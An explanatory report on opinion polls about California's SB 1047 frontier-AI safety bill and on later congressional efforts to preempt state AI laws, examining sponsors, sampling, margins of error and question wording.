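# Public polling on SB 1047 and on state versus federal AI regulation

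## The bill, the moratorium and how to read a poll about them

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety measures against catastrophic harm. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Before the veto, supporters and opponents published polls of Californians in which support for the bill ranged from 28% to 77%.

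The dispute then moved to Washington and turned to preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. In some national polls, majorities opposed blocking state AI laws, while in others, larger majorities supported a single national policy. The proposals changed several times and pollsters worded their questions differently, so respondents were not all answering the same question.

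### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the bill to apply to a small group of companies. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power in training. It also covered versions of those models whose fine-tuning (extra training) cost more than $10 million.

According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), the bill would have required these developers to guard a model against unauthorised access and misuse, and to keep the ability to shut it down completely. Before using or releasing the model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as the spread of biological or nuclear weapons, an event with mass casualties, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They would also have had to write a safety protocol, publish it in redacted form and review it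 every year. An outside auditor would have checked compliance annually, and the state attorney general could have sued. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to know who their customers were.

In mid-August 2024, shortly before the final votes, Wiener accepted amendments that softened the bill. They required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than provide the "reasonable assurance" in the original draft. They also removed the criminal penalties for perjury, reduced the attorney general's power to act before harm occurred, and replaced a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, with a nine-member board. Some of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, an AI company the bill would have regulated, which then gave the bill measured support.

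Some of the polls describe the bill as it stood before the amendments. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, asked Californians whether they supported creating the Frontier Model Division, according to the questionnaire in Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). Six weeks later the bill no longer included the division.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones used in risky settings might be just as dangerous.

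### The argument for waiting for Congress

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing mostly that it would hamper innovation. OpenAI also argued that the national security risks the bill dealt with, such as weapons proliferation, are more properly a federal matter. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed the bill too, and eight California Democrats in the House, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Governor Newsom, a fellow Democrat, to veto it. Part of Lofgren's case, as quoted by Kohler, was that the bill imposed "premature requirements" based on an underdeveloped science of AI safety.

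Supporters replied that there was no federal law to wait for. Anthropic doubted that either Congress or the free market would deal adequately with catastrophic risks, and thought serious misuse might be only one to three years away. More than a dozen states had already passed comprehensive data privacy laws since 2018, while Congress had passed none. Newsom partly agreed in his veto message, writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted while Congress failed to act.

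Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that preempted SB 1047, and he did not defend state regulation as a matter of principle. A voter could likewise support the state bill and prefer a national law without inconsistency, so a poll that measures only one of these opinions would give an incomplete picture of that voter's views.

### Attempts at preemption, 2025–2026

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included the ten-year moratorium. According to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research group, the clause would have preempted all state laws aimed specifically at AI and replaced them "with essentially nothing". On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

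Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that in November Republicans were circulating new language to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Negotiators left it out of the compromise text in early December. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some federal broadband funding for states whose laws the administration found onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress. In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that imposed "undue burdens". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would have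 let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, but barred them from regulating how companies develop AI.

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the next proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would stop states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, though they could still regulate its use. The affected laws included a California requirement to publish summaries of training data and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

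Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in return for preempting state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and would face liability of up to $1 million a day for violations. SB 1047 had addressed a similar subject. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objected that the draft turned a floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". LawAI thought Congress should reject the draft as written but called a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers "an excellent first step". Democrats were divided, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported within the week that a leading House Democrat had undercut the plan.

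Obernolte and Trahan returned on 23 July with a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte's office announced it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), which promises a uniform national standard on transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk, to prevent a "patchwork" of state regulations. Opponents of state AI laws use "patchwork" to mean many differing laws in force at once, and the word also appears in poll questions. Capitol Releases collected reactions praising the new bill's preemption as narrower than the June draft's. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had signed the 2024 letter asking for a veto of SB 1047, was among the bill's backers.

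By late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that Congress was unlikely to act on the larger dangers of AI before the midterm elections. Democrats won both chambers in November. In a letter published on 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked the candidates for majority leader for a plan on their first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Four days later one of them, Chris Van Hollen, proposed mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers. The other, Chuck Schumer, promised through a spokesperson to "hit the ground running" in January, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026),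 an Associated Press report of 4 December, reported that the incoming majority was still arguing for action.

Preemption remains unsettled. In his letter, Hickenlooper asks for federal rules but doesn't address what should happen to state ones. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must also get past a president who prefers light regulation. The FRONTIER Act lapses in January unless the old Congress passes it.

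"Preemption" has therefore meant both a ten-year ban with no accompanying federal rules and a three-year limit on one class of state laws, combined with federal safety duties. The phrase "state AI laws" is just as broad. It includes Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and Utah's requirement that chatbots disclose that they are AI, neither of which has much to do with SB 1047.

### What goes into a poll

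A poll starts with a sponsor, the organisation that pays for it and usually has a say in the questions. The sponsor is normally distinct from the firm that conducts the interviews. A sponsor with a stake in the result need not falsify anything to influence it, since it can choose the wording and decide which results to release. The main sponsors of the polls on SB 1047 and preemption all had a position:

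- AIPI, which commissions polls as part of its advocacy, wants stricter government control of advanced AI and supported SB 1047.
- The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's largest business lobby, opposed the bill.
- The bill's co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, three advocacy groups that campaigned for its passage. (In Sacramento a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that puts it forward, a different sense from the sponsor of a poll.)
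- Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, campaigns for state laws on child safety and opposed the moratorium.
- The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank on marriage and the family, also opposed blocking state laws.
- TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, opposed SB 1047 and wants one national standard.

The pollster then decides whom to interview. A sample of adults includes people who cannot vote. Registered voters are a narrower group, and likely voters, whom the pollster identifies by past turnout or stated intention, are narrower still. Likely voters tend to be older and better educated than adults as a whole, so two well-conducted polls in the same week can differ for this reason alone.

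Pollsters commonly reach them in two ways. An online panel consists of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for a small reward. A voter file is the official list of registered voters, from which a pollster can draw names at random and contact them by phone, text or email. The file's advantage is that everyone on it is a real registered voter with a known voting history, but most of the people contacted never answer. An online panel is self-selected before any survey begins, because its members chose to join.

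A poll's respondents will not match the population, so the pollster corrects for this by weighting their answers. If graduates make up 80% of a sample but only half of the population, each graduate's answer counts for less than one response and each non-graduate's counts for more. AIPI's poll of 9 July 2024 surveyed 1,000 Californians through web panels and weighted their answers by education, gender, race, survey engagement and the 2020 election results.

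### Margin of error and effective sample size

The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone would usually move a result. For a simple random sample of *n* people, and a result near 50%, the margin at the customary 95% level of confidence is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*) = 0.98 / √*n*

With 1,000 respondents, this formula gives 0.031, or about ±3.1 percentage points. AIPI reported ±5.2 for its 1,000. A random sample of about 355 people would have that margin, since (0.98 / 0.052)² is about 355. For estimating a percentage, AIPI's 1,000 interviews therefore carried about as much information as 355 random ones.

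Weighting is the usual cause of such a loss. In the example above, a sample of 1,000 has 800 graduates and 200 non-graduates, but the population is evenly split. Each graduate gets a weight of 0.625 and each non-graduate a weight of 2.5, so the 200 non-graduates account for half the result. The standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that gives 640, with a margin of ±3.9. AIPI weighted on five characteristics at once, so its larger loss is not surprising. AIPI was at least open about the loss, while many pollsters print the ±3.1 margin for an unweighted sample, which makes their polls look more precise than they are.

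Results for subgroups are much less certain than results for the full sample. If a quarter of AIPI's effective sample were Republicans, the margin of error for Republicans alone would be about ±10 points.

None of this comes close to explaining the spread in the SB 1047 polls. If two independent polls have margins of error of ±5.2 and ±3.1 points, the gap between them due to chance would usually be within about 6 points (the square root of 5.2² + 3.1²), but the published figures for support were 49 points apart. Margins of error are also calculated on the assumption of something like random selection, which an online panel only approximates, and they don't include error caused by the questions.

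### Order, answer options and wording

Readers can look for those errors in the topline, the document that gives each question's exact wording and the overall percentages. AIPI's topline shows that respondents first answered a question on the bill as a whole, then went through eight of its provisions one at a time, most of them on safety. They then read both sides' arguments for a second time before AIPI asked whether Newsom should sign. By then they had spent several minutes on the contents of the bill, which few voters do.

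The same topline shows the effect of the answer options. When asked how their state representatives should vote, 38% of respondents chose "not sure". Three questions later, AIPI asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, with no option for being unsure, and 60% picked "just right". Many of them must have answered "not sure" to the earlier question, and they probably used the middle option as a substitute for "don't know".

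A poll question's wording matters most when people know little about the subject. Someone who has argued about abortion for twenty years will give much the same answer however a pollster phrases the question. People who have never heard of a bill have no opinion to report, so those who answer form one from whatever the question tells them. In an experiment published in 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion.

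SB 1047 was probably not much more familiar to most Californians, so pollsters described the bill, often giving arguments for it, against it or both before asking for an opinion. Critics sometimes call a slanted question of this kind a push poll, but strictly speaking, a push poll is persuasion disguised as a survey, run by people with no real interest in the answers.

Omitting a fact from a bill's description can tilt a poll's result, and not always in the sponsor's favour. In its opening question, AIPI told respondents that the bill applied to "companies that develop advanced AI" but did not mention the $100 million threshold. It then relayed opponents' worry that such laws would hit small developers hardest. Respondents who had followed the debate could weigh the threshold against that worry, but those hearing of SB 1047 for the first time had no way of knowing it existed.

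## How support for SB 1047 depended on the description of the bill

Pollsters asked Californians about SB 1047 in at least six statewide polls between May and September 2024. In five of them, respondents learned that the bill dealt with catastrophic dangers from AI, and support ranged from 59% to 77%. In the other, respondents read about a new regulator and fines for startups, and support was 28%.

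### The supporters' polls, May to early August

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's co-sponsors, commissioned the first poll. David Binder Research, a firm that polls mainly for campaigns and advocacy groups, interviewed 800 likely voters from 18 to 22 May, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points. This is probably the best sample of the series because the firm used the voter file, reached people by phone, text and email, and offered interviews in English and Spanish.

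David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described a proposal requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to test them for safety risks before release. If a test showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the attorney general. Overall, 77% of respondents supported the proposal, including 55% of all respondents who supported it strongly. Support was 82% among Democrats and 73% among Republicans. After respondents received more information about the core provisions, overall support rose to 82%.

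Respondents had heard no argument against the proposal and nothing about its cost when 77% of them supported it. Few people object to testing a dangerous product and adding reasonable safeguards, so the figure is better evidence of support for the bill's aim than for the bill itself.

In AIPI's 9 July poll, 1,000 Californians read that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken "appropriate precautions". They then read supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' warnings about red tape and companies leaving California. The bill had 59% support, with 20% opposed and 22% unsure. Republican support fell from 73% in May to 44%, with 33% opposed. The two polls reached people in different ways, but the opposing arguments probably account for much of the drop.

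Support also varied by provision: 74% for a general requirement of safety measures, 70% for liability, 54% for a public cloud computing platform, and 53% for the Frontier Model Division. The AI Policy Institute's press release, *New Poll*, gives 73% support for testing models for catastrophic capabilities, but the topline lists 67% for testing and 73% for an emergency shutdown capability.

The release also featured the 64% support among people who worked in tech, as did Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). The tables in AI Policy Institute's *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Croostabs* (2024) give reason to doubt that finding. Only 46% of the tech workers wanted their legislators to vote for the bill, but in the next question 64% wanted Newsom to sign it. Among all respondents, the two figures were 47% and 52%. The 18-point jump among tech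 workers suggests that the group was small or that its members had not thought much about their answers.

AIPI polled another 1,000 voters online on 4 and 5 August, with a margin of ±4.9 points, and found 65% in support and 25% opposed. Anthropic was then asking for changes to the bill, and the poll went through several of them. As reported in AI Policy Institute's *Poll*, its release on the survey, majorities preferred the stricter version each time:

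- 69% wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% preferred to hold companies liable only after a catastrophe.
- 69% wanted broad whistleblower protections that covered contractors and any safety concern, against 17% for narrower ones.
- 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division and 16% wanted to remove it.
- 51% thought companies should not be able to redact their published safety protocols, and 25% thought they should.

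Wiener's mid-August amendments made some of these changes, though Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, had said that voters rejected them. Colson inferred a lot from questions about details that hardly any respondent could have known beforehand. People who have just read about biological weapons will tend to pick the safer-sounding of two options, whether or not they have a view on redaction. The answers are fair evidence that respondents generally preferred strictness, but not that they had considered and rejected each amendment.

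### Whether support grew between July and August

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who supported the bill and covered the fight over it, wrote in the Guardian column *Californians Want Controls on AI* (2024) that the majorities for the bill grew over time. Support rose from 59% to 65% between AIPI's first two polls, but chance could explain a change of that size.

Dividing each margin of error by 1.96 gives its standard error, a measure of the typical sampling error. That is 2.65 points for July (5.2 / 1.96) and 2.50 for August (4.9 / 1.96). The standard error of the difference between the polls is

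√(2.65² + 2.50²) ≈ 3.65

The rise from 59% to 65% is about 1.7 standard errors, based on the sampling error at those percentages. This is short of 1.96, the customary threshold for statistical significance. If opinion had not changed, two such polls would still differ by at least this much about one time in eleven.

The other answers are also evidence against a shift in the bill's favour. Opposition rose too, from 20% to 25%, while the share without an opinion fell from 22% to about 10%. Among respondents who took a side, support was 75% in July and 72% in August. Support for the separate provisions rose by similar amounts. Support for liability, for instance, rose from 70% to 80%. More people may have made up their minds in those four weeks, but a difference in who answered, or in how easily they could choose "not sure", would produce the same pattern.

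### The Chamber of Commerce poll

The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the business coalition against the bill, hired Bold Decision to conduct its poll. The firm interviewed 1,005 likely voters online from 9 to 12 August. It reported a margin of error of ±3.09 points, which does not account for weighting.

*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), the firm's memo on the results, contains the full text of the questions. Just before the question on SB 1047, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. The firm then asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry, and 80% called it very or somewhat important. After reading a description of the bill, 28% of respondents supported it, 46% opposed it, and 26% were neutral.

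The table sets that description beside AIPI's July wording and the bill as it stood in early August, before the amendments.

| Subject | Chamber's question | AIPI's question | The bill in early August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups | "Small startup companies" might have to pay fines | Opponents worry that small and open-source developers would be hit hardest | Covered only models costing at least $100 million to train |
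| Fines | "Tens of millions of dollars" for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats" | Liability for catastrophic harm if the developer did not take precautions | Let the attorney general sue over breaches of the safety duties, in some cases before any harm |
| New agency | An agency to "determine how AI models can be developed" | Absent from the opening question; a later one covered a division to "oversee developer compliance" | Created the Frontier Model Division, but left developers to write their own safety protocols |
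| Catastrophic harm | Absent | Safety tests, cyberattacks and biological weapons | The bill's main subject |
| Companies leaving | "Some say" companies would take jobs and investment elsewhere | Opponents say the bill would push companies out of California | A prediction about the bill's effects |

The Chamber's statement about startups was the most misleading. A company that can spend $100 million on training one model is not what people ordinarily call a small startup, and The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, reported that no known model was estimated to have cost that much. The Chamber's statement about the size of the fines was more defensible. The bill capped a first penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training and later ones at 30%, so fines could reach tens of millions of dollars, but only for developers that had spent many times as much on training.

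The Chamber correctly said the bill would create a new state body but exaggerated its powers. Wiener's amendments removed that body from the bill within days after the last interview. When the Chamber promoted the poll in late August, just before the final votes, part of its question described a provision no longer in the bill.

AIPI's wording also had gaps. It left out the $100 million threshold and described developers as liable once a catastrophe had happened, although the July version of the bill let the attorney general act before then. AIPI clearly knew about that power, since it asked voters a month later whether to keep it. Respondents in July therefore judged a somewhat milder bill than the one before the legislature.

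Respondents in both polls read that companies might leave the state, so that argument cannot explain the gap between 59% and 28%. Only AIPI's respondents were also told what the bill was for, and the Chamber's poll presented the opponents' claim about startups as fact.

### The dispute over the wording

Wiener called the Chamber's question "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from the bill's language, and pointed to the text on financial penalties. That is a reasonable defence of the figure for fines, but not of what the question said about startups and bureaucrats. *The American Prospect* also reported that the Chamber got the result into Politico's California newsletter before publishing the full questions. A Democratic strategist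 unconnected to the bill told the magazine that the question was "really badly biased" and that AIPI's was much fairer.

Bold Decision interviewed a normal sample and reported the answers, so its poll was not a push poll in the strict sense. Read as a test of the opponents' message, the result suggests that most voters who hear only that case will not support the bill, though even then opposition fell short of a majority. Rosenblatt goes further in the summary, claiming that likely voters "express great concern" about the bill's effect on innovation and jobs. None of the five questions in the memo was about such a concern, which appears only in the description that respondents had to read.

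Opponents dismissed the favourable polls as biased, and Lovely acknowledged that groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted all of them. In its July and August releases, AIPI gave its core mission as "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI, and described polling as a way to build relationships with lawmakers and press them to act.

AIPI's wording can also be criticised. It had the bill's opponents say that supporters were "fear mongering", which sounds more like an insult than an argument. Opponents' more serious objections, such as the effect on competition or the case for leaving long-term risks to the federal government, were missing or reduced to a phrase, while the supporters' argument mentioned biological weapons.

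AIPI's third poll, published in August, found 70% support, with a margin of error of about ±4.2 points. The group's headline was that seven in ten Californians supported SB 1047 and would blame Newsom for an AI-enabled catastrophe if he vetoed it. In the early-August poll, 65% supported the bill and 70% agreed most with supporters' arguments, a figure easily confused with the third poll's 70% support. The third poll's question opened with the same sentence as July's, and the 11-point rise since July is too large to be explained by sampling chance. The poll still came from the same advocacy group, whose critics did not accept its wording.

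### The poll written by both sides

In September AIPI tried to address that criticism by writing a poll with an opponent of the bill. Colson drafted the questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, called this an "adversarial collaboration", meaning a study that people on opposite sides of a dispute design together. AIPI surveyed 1,018 likely voters through online panels on 13 and 14 September, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points.

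AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* prints the first question in full. The question lists safety protocols, audits, certification of compliance, the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue, all of which were in the bill that reached Newsom. It then gives a much stronger opposing argument than in July, that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which opponents consider essential to competition and even to safety research. The supporters' usual argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons follows.

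The result was 62% in support and 25% opposed, with majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%) in support. This is the best single estimate of how Californians responded to a fair description of SB 1047. It is close to AIPI's early-August result of 65% to 25%, so the slant in AIPI's own wording probably shifted the result by a few points at most. The 8-point drop from the late-August poll is larger than chance would usually produce. Better opposing arguments, the narrower sample of likely voters, or a month of public campaigning against the bill may have caused it.

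Some possible problems remained despite Ball's involvement. AIPI still used online panels and weighted the answers by the same five characteristics as in July, so any fault in that method would affect this poll too. The supporters' argument came last, right before respondents answered, which may have helped it a little. The question again referred only to "large AI models" and omitted the $100 million threshold.

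### The national poll

YouGov polled 1,136 registered voters across the United States from 11 to 13 September for Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of SB 1047. The group's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports that 78% supported the bill and 80% wanted Newsom to sign it. It also cites a Latino Community Foundation poll in which 75% of California's Latino voters supported the bill.

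Campaigners used the national figure heavily. On a page of their campaign site titled *Help spread the word!*, the bill's sponsors asked influencers to record videos for Newsom and told them that "80% of Americans support this common-sense regulation".

The poll is weak evidence about Californians, because a national sample of that size would include little more than a hundred of them. The other respondents would not lose jobs or tax revenue if AI companies left California, could not vote for or against Newsom as governor, and had seen less of the debate. YouGov also described the bill in almost the same words as David Binder Research had in May, with no opposing argument, and got almost the same result. Such similar results from two quite different groups support the idea that the description produced the high figure.

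### How firm the support was

In AIPI's July poll, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% wanted their state representatives to vote for it. The share against also fell, from 20% to 15%, while the share answering "not sure" rose to 38%. Respondents had read a good deal about the bill by then, so a lack of information probably doesn't explain the increase. Many people apparently liked the idea of the bill but did not feel able to tell a legislator how to vote on it.

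The September poll shows a similar decline as respondents read more about the debate. After the first question, they read further arguments, including the opponents' case that AI law should focus on current harms and leave long-term risks to the national government. When asked which side they agreed with, 54% chose the supporters and 28% the opponents. After respondents saw lists of prominent people and organisations on each side, the split was 48% to 33%, with 19% unsure. The lead had shrunk from 37 points on the first question to 15. Part of that may be due to the change of question, since agreeing with a bill's supporters is not quite the same as supporting the bill.

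The lists affected the parties differently. Between the second and third of these questions, agreement with the supporters fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats but barely changed among Republicans, going from 46% to 47%. The opponents' list included Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, the Democratic mayor of San Francisco, while the supporters' list included Elon Musk. Many Democrats probably based their answers on those names. Public figures on both sides were campaigning over the bill by then, so this final question was arguably closer than a neutral summary to what a voter following the news would encounter.

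In July, 47% of voters said their representative's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote, 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that person, and 16% said less likely. The 38% is probably too high, since people who have just answered a dozen questions about AI regulation are bound to give it more weight than they would when voting.

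## What voters said about blocking state AI laws

The moratorium was easier to describe in a poll than SB 1047 because its main idea fits into one sentence, and the results also varied less. In five national polls between May and November 2025, 52% to 59% of respondents opposed blocking state AI laws. Support ranged more widely, from 18% to 35%, mainly because more people were unsure on some questions than on others.

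### The moratorium in one sentence

YouGov asked the first of these questions from 19 to 21 May 2025, just before the House vote. It asked 1,149 adult citizens from its online panel whether they supported or opposed each policy on a list, including "Banning U.S. states from regulating artificial intelligence for the next 10 years". YouGov's topline report, *Policy Support* (2025), shows that 56% opposed the ban, 18% supported it and 27% were not sure. The margin of error, which allows for weighting, is ±3.7 points. The report names no outside sponsor.

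Republicans opposed the ban on state AI regulation by 55% to 21%, but backed accepting a luxury jet from Qatar by 52% to 28%. Several policies listed alongside the ban came from the Trump administration, which might have led the president's critics to reject the whole list, but that can't explain the Republican answers.

On 18 June YouGov asked a similar question of 763 people who had voted in 2024, this time for the Institute for Family Studies. It asked whether they supported or opposed congressional legislation that would "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years", and gave no argument for either side. The institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55% opposed it, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. The most common answer was "strongly oppose", at 36%, while 7% strongly supported it.

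The two results are almost identical, despite the change from "banning" to "block" and from adults to voters. But both samples came from YouGov's panel, so any fault in the panel would probably affect both. The June question described the House version of the moratorium. By the time the institute published the result, the Senate version let states keep regulating AI if they gave up certain federal funds, including broadband money.

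### The Echelon survey and the 81% figure

The polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters for Common Sense Media from 20 to 22 May, with a margin of error of ±3.4 points. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the budget bill. 25% supported it, according to Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation*. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%.

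Tying the ban to the budget bill made the answers harder to interpret. Some respondents may have opposed the ban because they disliked the bill or thought AI policy did not belong in it. Others may have accepted the ban because they wanted the bill to pass, which could be why Republican support was 10 points higher than in YouGov's list.

The survey also asked a good deal about children, and 93% of voters said they were concerned about them seeing highly sexualised AI-generated content. When asked to choose, 86% preferred protecting young people online to avoiding regulation for the sake of growth. Common Sense Media's release lists these findings before those on the ban. If respondents answered the questions in that order, they would already have been thinking of state AI laws as protection for children when asked about the ban. The effect was probably small, because opponents of the ban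 led by 34 points, compared with 38 in a YouGov poll the same week that didn't ask such questions alongside the one on the ban.

The survey's most quoted figure, 81%, comes from a different question. Echelon asked whether respondents agreed that AI advances are exciting but risky, and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". 81% agreed and 11% disagreed. The blog post *A Dangerous Disconnect* (2025) reported this as 81% of voters opposing the moratorium, which is 22 points more than the share who opposed it when Echelon asked directly.

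The statement is hard to disagree with because it combines a mild remark about AI with a conclusion about states, and describes the ban as forcing them onto the sidelines. People also tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, whatever the subject. And a person could agree with this one while supporting a shorter ban, or a ban combined with federal rules.

The two questions measured different things. Since 81% of the sample agreed with the statement and 59% opposed the ban, at least 22% agreed with the statement without opposing the ban. At least 6% agreed with the statement and supported the ban, since 25% supported the ban and only 19% did not agree with the statement.

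Adding to the confusion, the same share, 81%, agreed that Congress should not stop states from making or enforcing their own laws to protect children's safety and privacy online. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from a consumer advocacy group, lists this result under the heading that Americans reject preemption. The memo quotes the statement correctly and also gives the direct result, but protecting children is the most popular reason for a state AI law, so support for it is weak evidence of support for other state AI laws.

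### The defence bill

The Institute for Family Studies and YouGov asked about preemption again in November 2025, when Republican leaders were considering including it in the annual defence bill. They asked whether respondents supported or opposed using "a military spending bill" to stop state regulation of AI. Overall, 57% opposed this, 19% supported it and 24% were unsure. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%, with 32% unsure, and Harris voters by 70% to 14%.

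No one had published the provision's text yet, so the pollsters could not specify how long the provision would last or which laws it would affect. Some voters may also have favoured preemption but objected to putting it in a military bill. But the result barely differed from June's, when the question had not mentioned any larger bill, so that objection probably accounts for little of the opposition.

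Demand Progress, a progressive group campaigning against the provision, commissioned a more detailed poll from Tavern Research. The firm surveyed 2,257 likely voters online on 24 and 25 November, with a margin of error of ±2.4 points. Respondents read about a bill to prevent states from passing their own AI laws, then chose between two statements. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) shows that 52% said states should be allowed to make such laws, 35% said they should not, and 12% were unsure.

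The questions before this one favoured the sponsor's side. They were about whether technology companies could be trusted on safety, whether they had too much influence, and whether developers should have to meet national safety standards. Support for blocking state laws was still the highest of the five polls, possibly because the question wrote out both positions. Fewer people answered "not sure", and most of the difference from the Institute for Family Studies' poll was added support for blocking state laws. Some people who were unsure in the earlier polls may therefore have been sympathetic to preemption.

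Demand Progress made a more serious mistake in its press release, reporting that 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to oppose preemption. According to the topline, Tavern asked that question only of people who had identified themselves as Democrats. The "independents" must have been a small group whom the firm classified differently elsewhere in the survey, so they cannot represent independent voters in general.

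### The 2026 district polls

The next polls were about the bill that Obernolte and Trahan were still negotiating in May 2026. That month, the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group campaigning against the bill, hired Public Policy Polling to survey voters in each representative's district.

Public Policy Polling surveyed 866 likely primary voters in Obernolte's California district on 14 and 15 May, nearly all of them by text message. Its *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026) contains the full wording. Respondents read that Obernolte's legislation would "weaken or water down existing California laws" protecting people from AI's worst harms, including massive loss of life and biological and chemical weapons. When asked whether Congress should weaken or keep these laws, 56% said keep them, 16% said weaken them, and 29% were unsure.

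A second question said the legislation would weaken laws protecting children from chatbot-related suicide, sexual exploitation, psychosis and addiction. Respondents opposed weakening those laws by 58% to 17%. Surprisingly, 42% did not take the sponsor's side, even though the alternative was weakening protections for children. Some may have doubted that the question described the bill accurately.

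The survey in Trahan's Massachusetts district polled 637 likely voters on 19 and 20 May. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 63% opposed weakening catastrophic-risk laws and 71% opposed weakening chatbot laws. The margins of error were ±3.3 points in California and ±3.9 in Massachusetts.

These are real surveys with loaded questions, like the Chamber of Commerce's on SB 1047 but from the other side. The California questions stated the opponents' prediction as fact and did not mention any federal rules that might replace the state laws. The draft released on 4 June included some, such as transparency requirements and third-party audits, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). It also left states free to regulate the use of AI. The Tech Oversight Project argued that companies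 would claim chatbot safety laws also regulated development, which is a reasonable worry about how courts might read the bill, but respondents were not told that this interpretation was disputed. The polls are therefore poor evidence of voters' views on preemption, though they are good evidence that voters in both districts want protection from dangerous AI.

### Whether a federal standard would change the answer

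Supporters of preemption could object that most of these polls measured opinion on taking away state laws with nothing offered in return. That description fit the original moratorium, because the House bill contained no federal standard. The objection is stronger when advocates cite the 2025 results against later proposals that included one.

Near the end of Demand Progress' poll, Tavern asked whether there should be a single national standard that states could not add to, or a federal minimum that they could. Respondents preferred the minimum by 53% to 34%, although Republicans preferred the single standard by 46% to 38%. Tavern then presented the argument that blocking state regulation would make sense alongside a federal standard with transparency requirements for major AI companies. 56% thought states should still be allowed to add their own rules, while 31% thought blocking them would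 make sense.

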